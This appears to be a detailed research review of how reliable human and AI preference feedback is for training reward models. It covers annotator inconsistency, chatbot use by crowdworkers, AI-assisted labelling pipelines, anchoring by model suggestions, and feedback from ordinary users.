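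The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a named school records and shares students' grades, and the second asks what personal details it holds on them. An annotator who rates the second 20 points higher is making a sensible distinction, but the difference counts as inconsistency in the 36% figure.

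The other three pairs ask for the same thing in different words, and they give better evidence. In 16.7% of the 281 judgements on these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same while suppressing the automatic shutdown. In 7.9% of judgements on the four unequal pairs, annotators rated the milder prompt well above the worse one. Together, these serious inconsistencies make up 11.6% of the judgements. This is a more credible estimate than 36%, although it still depends on one researcher's decision about which prompts were equivalent.

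In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved the same prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues read these and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as an unsettled genuine preference. Because they had selected only cases with conflicting scores, these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in general. They also note that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classed as non-attitudes. But they had considered the content when classifying each case, so this is weak support for the categories.

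### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues next tested whether inconsistent annotators change the overall verdict on what is harmful. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so they used the spread of each person's ratings instead. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, the researchers calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random selection of the same annotator's ratings

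A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rated prompts on that theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the ratings. The researchers treated annotators above the median as highly inconsistent.

The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.19 points out of 100. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, but the paper's abstract presents the full 13.19 points as the shift that filtering causes.

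The abstract's other main figure is the 18.6% of prompts whose majority harm label changes after filtering. In the appendix's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 labels, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150, so if the dataset has about 150 prompts, the figure may combine both counts. In that case, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the labels of only about 11% of prompts.

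The choice of measure matters more than the arithmetic. Suppose five prompts concern computer security, two about breaking into systems and three about protecting them. One annotator rates all five at around 90. Another rates the two about breaking in at 90 and the other three at 10. The second annotator looks inconsistent because their ratings have a much larger spread, but they may have read the prompts more carefully. Their lower average might also partly explain why "inconsistent" annotators seemed more lenient. Filtering annotators by spread could remove people with unusual but real views, and a model trained on the remaining judgements might refuse more requests.

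Ghafouri and colleagues could reply that their tests compare annotators with themselves, not with the majority, so a consistent dissenter should pass. This argument holds for repeated items but not for the spread within a theme. They also found that age, politics, race and other traits barely predicted the ratio, which makes a filter less likely to exclude one demographic group.

Even so, removing people may be a crude fix, because in Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between annotators account for only about a tenth of the remaining variation in the ratio, while differences between themes account for about half. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, and suggest giving inconsistent judgements less weight as a milder alternative.

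### Weak preferences or none

Annotators' choices can be useful even when they vary. Economists describe such choices with random-utility models, in which a person prefers one option but doesn't always choose it. An annotator who picks the warm reply 75% of the time has a weak preference for it, and the Bradley-Terry formula can estimate the strength of that preference from the choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be reasonable, except when the choice is a non-attitude, with no leaning behind it, or varies with things a model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the responses. A more elaborate noise model could allow for all of this, but they argue that it would fail to separate problems that need different remedies. They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people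 who pass attention checks.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small experiment that tests preference comparisons more directly. People compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, with 73.9% agreement where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance, but it is what a random-utility model would predict. Because of this difference, the researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

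The 68% has more than one possible explanation. If participants had a weak preference on every pair and chose the response they preferred 80% of the time, two choices would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 68%. The result would be the same if they had a fixed preference on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%. (Both calculations ignore ties.) Showing each pair four times would barely help distinguish these cases, because all four choices would match 41% of the time in the first and 44% in the second. Repetition can therefore measure how unstable choices are, but using it to separate weak preferences from missing ones takes a great deal of data. Changing the wording or order is more informative, because it can reveal what the choices depend on.

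Some judgements are much steadier. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, their rating never moved by more than one point. Yet they often disagreed with one another about overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373), so annotators can each have a stable view even when they don't agree. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference, though.

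### Ratings and rankings

Psychologists have known since 1971 that people sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher value on the one they rejected. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for similar conflicts in feedback on AI responses. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated responses individually from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same responses in 500 pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgements in each format and checked whether the response with the higher rating was also the one people chose directly.

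The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, not much more than the 33% expected if the two sets of results were unrelated. Most of the conflicts were mild. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other did not, while in 14.2% the formats favoured opposite responses. Different annotators worked in each format, so some of the conflict may reflect differences between the annotators.

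The evaluation format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. The training data came from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human judgements. When people compared the chosen responses directly with those of a reference model, the rankings-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks 39.2%, and randomly chosen responses 33.9%. When people rated the responses separately, the gains over random choice were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5.0 percentage points. A developer who evaluated only by direct comparison would have concluded that rankings were clearly the better training data.

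Newer studies find closer agreement between formats, though none repeats the 2023 design. In *EuroExec* (2026), evaluators scored answers to executive decision tasks with a rubric and ranked them. The rankings correlated positively with the rubric scores, and more strongly when both came from the same evaluator. This supports the suspicion that using different people exaggerated the conflict in 2023. On one text dataset, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores and scores derived from people's pairwise comparisons.

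A correlation that high still allows many reversals between items of nearly equal quality, and Bansal and colleagues found that conflicting pairs tended to have closer ratings. Rankings may also be more stable than scores. When annotators for *From Citations to Contributions* scored the sections of 50 articles twice, they reproduced the order of the sections better than the exact scores.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides data for a stronger test. It contains 18,750 ratings and 12,500 pairwise choices for responses to the same 50 prompts, with 25 people judging each item. Averaging over 25 people instead of three would remove much of the noise and show more clearly how often ratings and pairwise choices really conflict.

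### When many judgements shift together

Annotators' choices may also vary with their working conditions. If a vendor's staff all work long shifts to the same targets, tiredness or time pressure could push many of them towards the same kind of response, such as whichever is quicker to read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, develop a theory of how raters' states, such as their mood and attention during the work, could shift many of their choices in the same direction. Their main example is psychological strain from distressing material, which they suggest could lead annotators to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance.

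The average shift in the data is f × δ, where f is the share of judgements that people make in the altered state and δ is the resulting change in the probability that they choose a particular response. Suppose annotators in a normal state would split evenly between the warm and the blunt reply. If strain affects 20% of judgements and makes the warm reply 15 percentage points more likely in those, its overall share rises to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly would score the warm reply 0.12 higher. Further training could magnify the difference. In the ideal case with β = 0.1, the trained model would give the warm reply about 77% of the time if both replies were equally likely before that training.

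These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from annotators. They offer a hypothesis, with algebra to show that it is possible. Most of the public evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderation, not preference comparisons. Their planned pilot study will test whether their measures can detect differences in the emotional style of models' responses, but it can't show that annotators' states caused any such differences.

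Related work provides some evidence of drift. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three, which may be a sign of fatigue. Agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the same batches. This suggests that their labels were diverging, since a shared bias could have left agreement unchanged or raised it.

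Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If n judgements all have a correlation of ρ with one another, for reasons unrelated to the responses, they carry as much information as

n/(1+(n−1)ρ)

independent judgements. With 100 judgements and a correlation of 0.05, this is 100/5.95, or about 17. The margin of error on an even split grows from about 10 percentage points to about 24. Collecting more from the same group hardly helps, since 1,000 judgements would still be worth fewer than 20. Recruiting from separate groups works much better. If the 100 judgements came from ten unrelated groups of ten, with the same correlation within each group, they would be worth about 69. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who supply preference data, so the true loss is unknown.

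A consistent shift in annotators' choices biases an estimate even if every annotator works independently, whereas correlation between their choices makes it less precise. In the example of strain, a million independent judgements would give a very precise estimate that 53% of choices favour the warm reply, when the figure without strain would be 50%.

Agreement scores can't reveal a change in preferences that annotators share, and neither can repeated items if the annotator is in the same state both times. A platform could detect such a change by showing the same comparisons at the start and end of a work shift, or by giving them to people who work under different conditions. It would need to record the time of each judgement and an identifier for each annotator, and keep the guidelines unchanged during the test.

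## How much of the feedback is still produced by people?

Some annotators secretly get their answers from a language model, so developers who think they are paying for human judgement are mistaken about what their data contains. Some developers also deliberately use models to label data, either to save money or to help annotators with difficult material. There are no reliable industry-wide figures for either practice, so the evidence comes from particular tasks and datasets.

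### Annotators who use a chatbot without saying so

The first estimates came from writing tasks. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries.

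Some of the same researchers repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about a third of the 168 workers given no instructions about chatbots used one. The researchers' classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text, but only 9% of the others. The classifier had no information about copying, so this difference is decent evidence that it was detecting real chatbot use.

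A second study, with 720 workers, tested ways to prevent chatbot use. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to about 16% when the researchers told workers directly not to use a chatbot and made copying harder, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. Asking people to write "in your own words" made little difference. Obvious signs, such as impossibly fast work or leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, identified 31 workers who had used one, and only 11 of them admitted it afterwards.

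*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of Prolific participants said they had used language models to help with open-ended survey questions. The survey covered about 800 people, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). About a quarter used chatbots sometimes, and fewer than 10% did so very frequently. The most common reason was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many used a chatbot when they found the instructions unclear. Self-reports may be too low, though anonymity and reassurance probably make people more candid. In this survey, the researchers promised participants that admitting chatbot use would not affect their eligibility for future studies.

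The 34% is a share of people, and the share of answers could be far smaller. If each of those people used a chatbot for one answer in twenty, chatbots would have affected under 2% of answers. Consistent with a low share, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that such submissions are uncommon, but that researchers routinely approve them.

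As part of that work, they surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants in July 2026. They asked about 500 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study. The rest took part in a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which ones. The difference between the average counts with and without the sensitive statement gives an estimate of how many people it applies to. The statement covered any past use of AI, including use that a study allowed, so a high figure wouldn't necessarily mean that many submissions were AI-assisted.

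Chatbot use by even a few annotators could still do a lot of damage to preference data, because a small group often supplies most of it. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 project. If a typical member of such a group copied every answer from a chatbot, about 4% of the dataset would come from the chatbot.

None of these studies measured preference comparisons, and the rate for those is probably different. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for a person and easy for a model. An annotator comparing the warm and blunt replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation can read both and click within a minute, and pasting everything into a chatbot would take about as long. The temptation is greater when the responses run to several pages, or when the platform also wants a written justification, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference.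 Software agents that can read a screen and click also remove the effort of copying.

There is little direct evidence on whether people who rate AI outputs use AI to do it. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate model outputs. This confirms that it happens even in relatively well-paid work, but not how often.

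### What researchers notice, and how they respond

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, most of them in language technology. One hundred had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, most often to evaluate model outputs, and 44 of these had noticed chatbot use in their data. The proportion was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may have been better at spotting it or simply have run more studies. People who worry about the problem were probably also more likely to take the survey. (Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to fill it in.)

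The 44 researchers relied mainly on an AI-like writing style, mentioned by 28 of them, and unusually fast completion, also mentioned by 28. Fourteen had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. Only five used automatic detectors.

Nearly all of the researchers had expected the problem before they collected data, and 31 had taken precautions. Of these, 21 warned workers against using chatbots, 19 used attention checks, 10 disabled copy and paste, and six added tests to keep out bots. Ten others had expected the problem but done nothing, and half of those said they were unsure what to do. Warnings are easy to add, but Velutharambath and colleagues point out that they may also give workers the idea of using a chatbot.

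After finding suspicious answers, 25 researchers excluded them and 12 kept them with a label. Six kept at least some of them without any special treatment, so later users of the data could not tell which answers were suspect. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions and seven withheld payment. These are harsh penalties to base on a judgement about style, particularly for someone who wrote a real opinion and had a chatbot correct the grammar. About half of the respondents who gave a view on acceptable use thought some assistance was fine, most often citing language polishing.

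### Detecting copied judgements

Detectors for machine-written text rely on statistical differences in style between human and machine writing. They become much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text or a person and a model wrote it together. They don't work on a preference comparison stored as a single click, because it contains no text to analyze.

A platform can monitor annotators' behaviour instead. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports experiments that recorded the typing, clicks and mouse movements of 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The researchers paid everyone, whether or not they suspected chatbot use. These records can reveal copying, but they can miss an annotator who reads a chatbot's verdict on a phone and clicks normally.

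In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed a method for detecting chatbot-copied answers that needs only the labels. They have a model answer the same questions, then measure whether annotators agree in ways that the model's answers don't explain. Measuring agreement alone isn't enough, because people who copy from the same chatbot also agree closely with one another.

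Suppose the platform groups all the comparisons for which GPT-4 prefers response A, and honest annotators also choose A in 80% of them. If their choices were unrelated within this group, two honest annotators would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). They actually match 78% of the time because they tend to reject A in the same cases, where they have noticed something GPT-4 missed. The method scores an annotator by how often they match a colleague on the same comparison, minus how often their answer matches the colleague's answer to a different comparison in the group. An honest annotator therefore scores 0.78 − 0.68, or 0.10. An annotator who copies GPT-4 always answers A and matches an honest colleague 80% of the time in both cases, so they score 0, although ordinary agreement would rank them above the honest annotator.

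The researchers tested the method on 10,461 preference comparisons, replacing some annotators' answers with GPT-4's labels, random labels, or labels that mostly repeated the most common answer. They measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen genuine annotator scores above a randomly chosen cheat. The new method reached 0.85, while four alternatives, including Dawid-Skene, scored between 0.65 and 0.70. In the worst tenth of trials, the alternatives fell to 0.45 or below, which is worse than guessing.

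Even 0.85 leaves many errors. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of honest annotators will catch about 57% of the cheats. If ten of 100 annotators are cheats, the platform would flag about six of them along with nine honest people. Such flags are accurate enough for choosing whose work to review but too unreliable to justify bans.

The method also works best when the platform runs the same model as the annotators who cheat, and the platform may not know which model that is. It can fail when an annotator forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. The researchers dismiss such strategies as too complicated to be common. That seems right for annotators who want to save effort, but less so for conscientious ones who consult a chatbot and change their minds.

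### Dividing the work between people and models

In AI feedback, developers use models instead of people to judge responses. Anthropic introduced this in 2022 for judgements about harmlessness. Many newer projects combine human and AI feedback, and two datasets from 2025 show different ways to choose which items people see.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes SynPref-40M, a dataset built from 40 million preference pairs in public datasets. People label a relatively small set of pairs, and language models label a larger one. The developers train a reward model on the language models' labels and test it on the human labels. They then focus further labelling on the reward model's weak spots. For each human-labelled pair the reward model gets wrong, the system finds up to eight similar unlabelled pairs and sends them to the language models, along with human-labelled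 examples to guide them. It finds fewer for pairs the reward model gets right, with four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.

The first stage produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. Models then processed the remaining tens of millions without human involvement, mostly by checking whether existing labels agreed with the trained reward models. The final curated set has 26 million pairs. Even if people had labelled every first-stage pair, they would have labelled only about 4% of the final set.

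That small human share seems to have been important. In a single-round test, filtering the new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points compared with giving them no examples.

But the people were not working alone. The protocol let annotators use search engines and leading chatbots, as long as they made the final decision themselves, and the developers still call the result human annotation. A further test separated the effects of this help:

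| What annotators had | Gain in reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the task and what a good response needs | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and chatbots | 3.2 |

Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on those subsets beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided annotators could be noise. The experiment supports using people with good tools much more strongly than it supports relying on quick, unaided choices. The benchmarks include mathematics, coding and factual questions, where tools help people find the right answer, so the same advantage might not appear for questions of tone.

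Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, send people the pairs that a model has probably labelled wrongly. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model favours the response GPT-4o chose. Strong agreement suggests that the label follows a clear pattern and is probably right. Where the reward model strongly favours the other response, they reverse the label. People judge pairs from the doubtful region in between, starting near the end of the ranking where labels are most likely to be wrong. Their answers count several times over in the next round of training.

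Accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labelled 7% of a dataset of Reddit summaries. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave only a small improvement. At 50 cents a judgement, labelling all 161,000 training pairs in the Anthropic dataset once would cost about $80,500. Labelling 6% would cost about $4,800, plus the cost of computing.

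These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because Xu and colleagues used a reward model to alter the reference labels. They recruited no new annotators and used the datasets' existing labels to stand in for people. But they first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the Anthropic data and 20% of the summaries. This presumably made the labels easier for another reward model to predict. For comparison, OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT predicted the choices of the annotators who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time.

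Xu and colleagues argue that the reversals mostly corrected mistakes. A model trained on the altered Anthropic labels beat a baseline in 55.7% of comparisons, against 51.0% for one trained on the originals. But the judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the test can't distinguish corrected mistakes from minority preferences that models' ratings don't reflect.

The selection method can also hide GPT-4o's biases from people. If GPT-4o consistently favours longer answers, the reward model will learn to favour them too, and the affected pairs will look confidently correct, so people would hardly ever see them. The researchers have someone check a sample from the confident region, but it is less than 0.1% of the data. This check would reveal a model that had badly misunderstood the task, but could easily miss a moderate bias.

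### Models and people applying the same rules

Models can closely match careful people when applying a written definition. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science papers, such as deciding whether a passage concerns taxes or contains moral rhetoric. Thirteen models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts per task with identical instructions. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases.

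The three researchers split the tasks by how well they agreed with one another. On the seven clearer tasks, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the researchers' agreement fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Models disagreed with people, and with one another, mostly on the texts that divided the researchers. Rewriting the instructions for one task raised human agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64 and also improved the results of most of the newer models.

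The researchers then recruited 165 crowdworkers, about 11 for each set of instructions, to label 20 texts each. The crowdworkers consistently agreed less with the three researchers than the models did. This seriously challenges the practice of hiring untrained workers for such tasks. However, the comparison probably favoured the models somewhat, because the researchers based their instructions on a template designed for prompting language models and drafted parts of them with GPT-5.5. Crowdworkers who had passed a calibration round, as many preference annotators must, might have done better.

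The results apply only partly to preference data. Some comparisons resemble text coding, such as when the guidelines tell annotators to prefer the factually correct response. But annotators have no such rule for choosing between a warm and a blunt reply. The closest task in the study was identifying emotive rhetoric, on which the three researchers agreed slightly less than chance would predict.

High agreement with people can also hide a loss of variety. Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A in every comparison. Two random people will agree 68% of the time, while a model that always picks A will agree with each person 80% of the time on average. The model looks like a better annotator than a person, but its labels leave out the view of one person in five. Nakamura and colleagues did not study preferences and do not claim that models share people's tastes.

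### People who see the model's answer first

Developers often say a process has a "human in the loop" when a person reviews a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how independent such reviewers are. They recruited 410 annotators on Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about Covid-19 in New York. Some annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels, and others saw none.

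When annotators worked without suggestions, 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen were also applied by a majority of them. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, that share rose to 81–87%, and the share applied by every annotator rose from 8% to 38%. Annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, whereas annotators who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found 19. Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 answers against labels from each group. GPT-4's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 with the unassisted labels and 0.79 with the assisted ones.

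The suggestions also didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the difference is due to an extra question about the suggestions. Annotators felt more confident with GPT-4's help, and they failed basic comprehension checks about as often as they did without it. Some may have accepted suggestions because the suggestions were better. The experiment can't rule this out, since the themes have no agreed correct answers, but it shows that the annotators' labels were no longer an independent check on the model.

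A model's reasons can influence people's judgments, as its labels can. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to rate how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each person saw an argument by GPT-4o for the answer, one against it, or both. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those an earlier study had collected without arguments, first for questions about social situations and then for general common sense.

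| GPT-4o's argument | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

An argument against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than a point, even on questions that people can answer without help. Arguments for correct answers also lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious as merely plausible makes people doubt it. Presenting both sides did not restore the original ratings, so showing annotators a balanced pair of arguments does not guarantee an unbiased judgement.

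### What models save and what they lose

Models cost little to run and can apply a long set of guidelines to millions of responses without the fatigue that affects human annotators. Using them in place of people is often worthwhile for checking facts, code or compliance with an explicit rule, because the errors an unaided annotator misses add no valuable human perspective.

The loss of variety is more serious for matters of taste or values. When people are divided between a warm reply and a blunt one, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies reflects the split. If a language model labels the same comparison a hundred times and picks the warm reply every time, a larger gap always fits the labels better, without limit. A developer could ask the language model to estimate how people would divide, but would need real people's judgements to check the estimate.

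Using several models helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that models' answers usually remained correlated even after accounting for another model's answer to the same question. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 for reasons unrelated to response quality would provide about as much information as two independent judges. Human annotators share biases too, especially if one vendor trained them all, but a developer can recruit people from elsewhere. Capable language models that learned from substantially different text are harder to find.

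The greatest risk is that models supply the training labels, help annotators check them and then evaluate the finished product. If all three stages shared a bias, the final evaluation would count it as good performance. To guard against this, a developer can have people judge a random sample of pairs, including those the models labeled with high confidence, without first seeing any model's label. A sample of 400 pairs would be enough to estimate how often people and the model agree, to within about five percentage points.

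## What changes when ordinary users supply the feedback?

The people who use an AI product can also judge its responses, usually without pay. They can supply far more judgements than a developer could afford to buy, and the questions are ones they wanted answered. But the developer loses most of its control over who judges, what they judge and how carefully they do it.

### Four ways to collect users' judgements

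The simplest method is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. Any user can click one, unpaid, though they may get a better model later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if one in a thousand had clicked once a week, OpenAI would have received half a million judgements a week. But each click concerns a single response. If a user panicking about a presentation gives a warm reply a thumbs-up, the developer doesn't learn whether that user would have preferred a blunt one.

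Some products ask users to choose between responses. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses to the same message and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) calls this feature comparison mode. The user gets a second answer but has to read both to compare them. The result is an ordinary preference comparison, except that the person choosing also wrote the prompt.

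Public comparison sites let people try models from many developers. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. (The Polish PLLuM team has a different annotation system of the same name.) A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In return, visitors get free access to leading models. The research firm Sacra reports 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026 and 82 million votes in total. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) mentions only "more than 10 million" evaluations, so the two sources are probably counting different things.

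Free access doesn't guarantee a lasting supply of votes. Yupp, a rival site with a similar offer, attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying AI labs, but found too little demand and closed on 31 March 2026, according to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Developers can also infer approval from what users do. Arena's Agent Mode, in which models carry out longer tasks, relies on signs such as users confirming success or correcting the model, according to Sacra. RedNote's developers similarly counted repeated searches when they tested their AI search model. People take part just by using the product and may not realise that their behaviour counts as feedback. Their behaviour can also be hard to interpret, since a user who leaves after one reply may have found what they needed or given up.

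Popularity is an equally indirect signal. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question, because votes depend partly on how many people saw the question. Higher-ranked answers tended to be more emotional and more memorably written, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with lower rank. A developer who rewarded a model for this kind of popularity might make its answers more stirring without making them more accurate. However, the study doesn't show that readers dislike reasoning, and it measured forum votes rather than chatbot feedback.

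### What users know and what they leave out

Users know what they meant by a request, while hired annotators often have to guess. For example, someone panicking about a presentation knows whether they wanted comfort or a checklist. Users may also know much more than hired annotators about a specialised subject, such as the software their own company runs.

Users choose whether to respond, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 people receive a reply and 800 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click a button, the developer gets eight thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44%. If those response rates were reversed, the approval rate would be 95%. Comparing two versions of a model partly avoids this problem, but only if users respond to both at similar rates.

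Users also have less reason than paid annotators to check facts. A user who doesn't know the answer to their own question may be unable to tell a correct reply from a confident mistake. Users can even rate advice before they have tried it. Someone with a presentation tomorrow can click thumbs-up tonight, before finding out whether the advice was any good.

Without guidelines, each user judges by their own standard. One thumbs-down may mean that the facts were wrong, another that the reply was too long, and a third that the model refused a request it should have refused. This variety helps developers learn what people want, but they can't treat all three clicks as evidence of the same fault.

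Most checks that platforms use on paid annotators don't work on ordinary users. Cai and Li point out that a company can't insert gold questions into a conversation, because the user decides what to ask, and that it can't require anyone to judge the same pair of responses twice. Experts could review users' choices, but they would have to read a new prompt and two new responses for each one.

### Estimating which users choose carefully

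Cai and Li propose a way to estimate how carefully a user chooses between responses, using only the user's choices. The company generates the two responses with different models, or different versions of one model, one of which usually gives better responses. Careful users should pick the better model's response more than half the time, while users who click at random should pick it half the time.

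They write the probability that a user picks the response from the stronger model, A, as

P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the average share of careful judgements that would favour A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. If μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks A 80% of the time, and a user with an η of 0.5 picks it 65% of the time. If both responses come from the same model, μ is 0.5 and every user is expected to pick A 50% of the time, so their choices can't be used to measure attentiveness.

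The company can't observe η, and it can't work out both η and μ from users' choices alone. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly guessing with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for all users. They suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons judged by engineers or language experts. They also assume that each user's attentiveness stays constant, and that careless users are equally likely to pick either answer.

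The algorithm is a form of expectation-maximisation that, like Dawid-Skene aggregation, alternates between two estimates. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, such as a mixture of one careful group and one casual group. It uses that guess and each user's choices to estimate how attentive the user is, then revises the guess to fit, and repeats until the estimates settle. The company can then drop the choices of users who were probably careless.

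For example, suppose half of all users are fully attentive and pick A with probability μ = 0.8, while the other half guess. Someone who picks A in 15 of 20 comparisons has a 92% chance of being attentive. With 13 picks the chance is 42%, and with 10 it is about 1%. The algorithm doesn't use the text of the prompts or responses.

Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users, with 400 users making 50 choices each in most experiments. When a user was attentive, a reward model made the choice. Otherwise, the choice was random. They then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on the choices of either all users or only the 80% with the highest estimated attentiveness. The table shows how often the trained model beat its original version on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset.

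| Attentive choices that favour A (μ) | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped only when one model was better than the other, consistent with the theory. In the main experiments, which used two datasets, it raised the win rate by one to six percentage points. The best share of users to keep depended on how many were careless.

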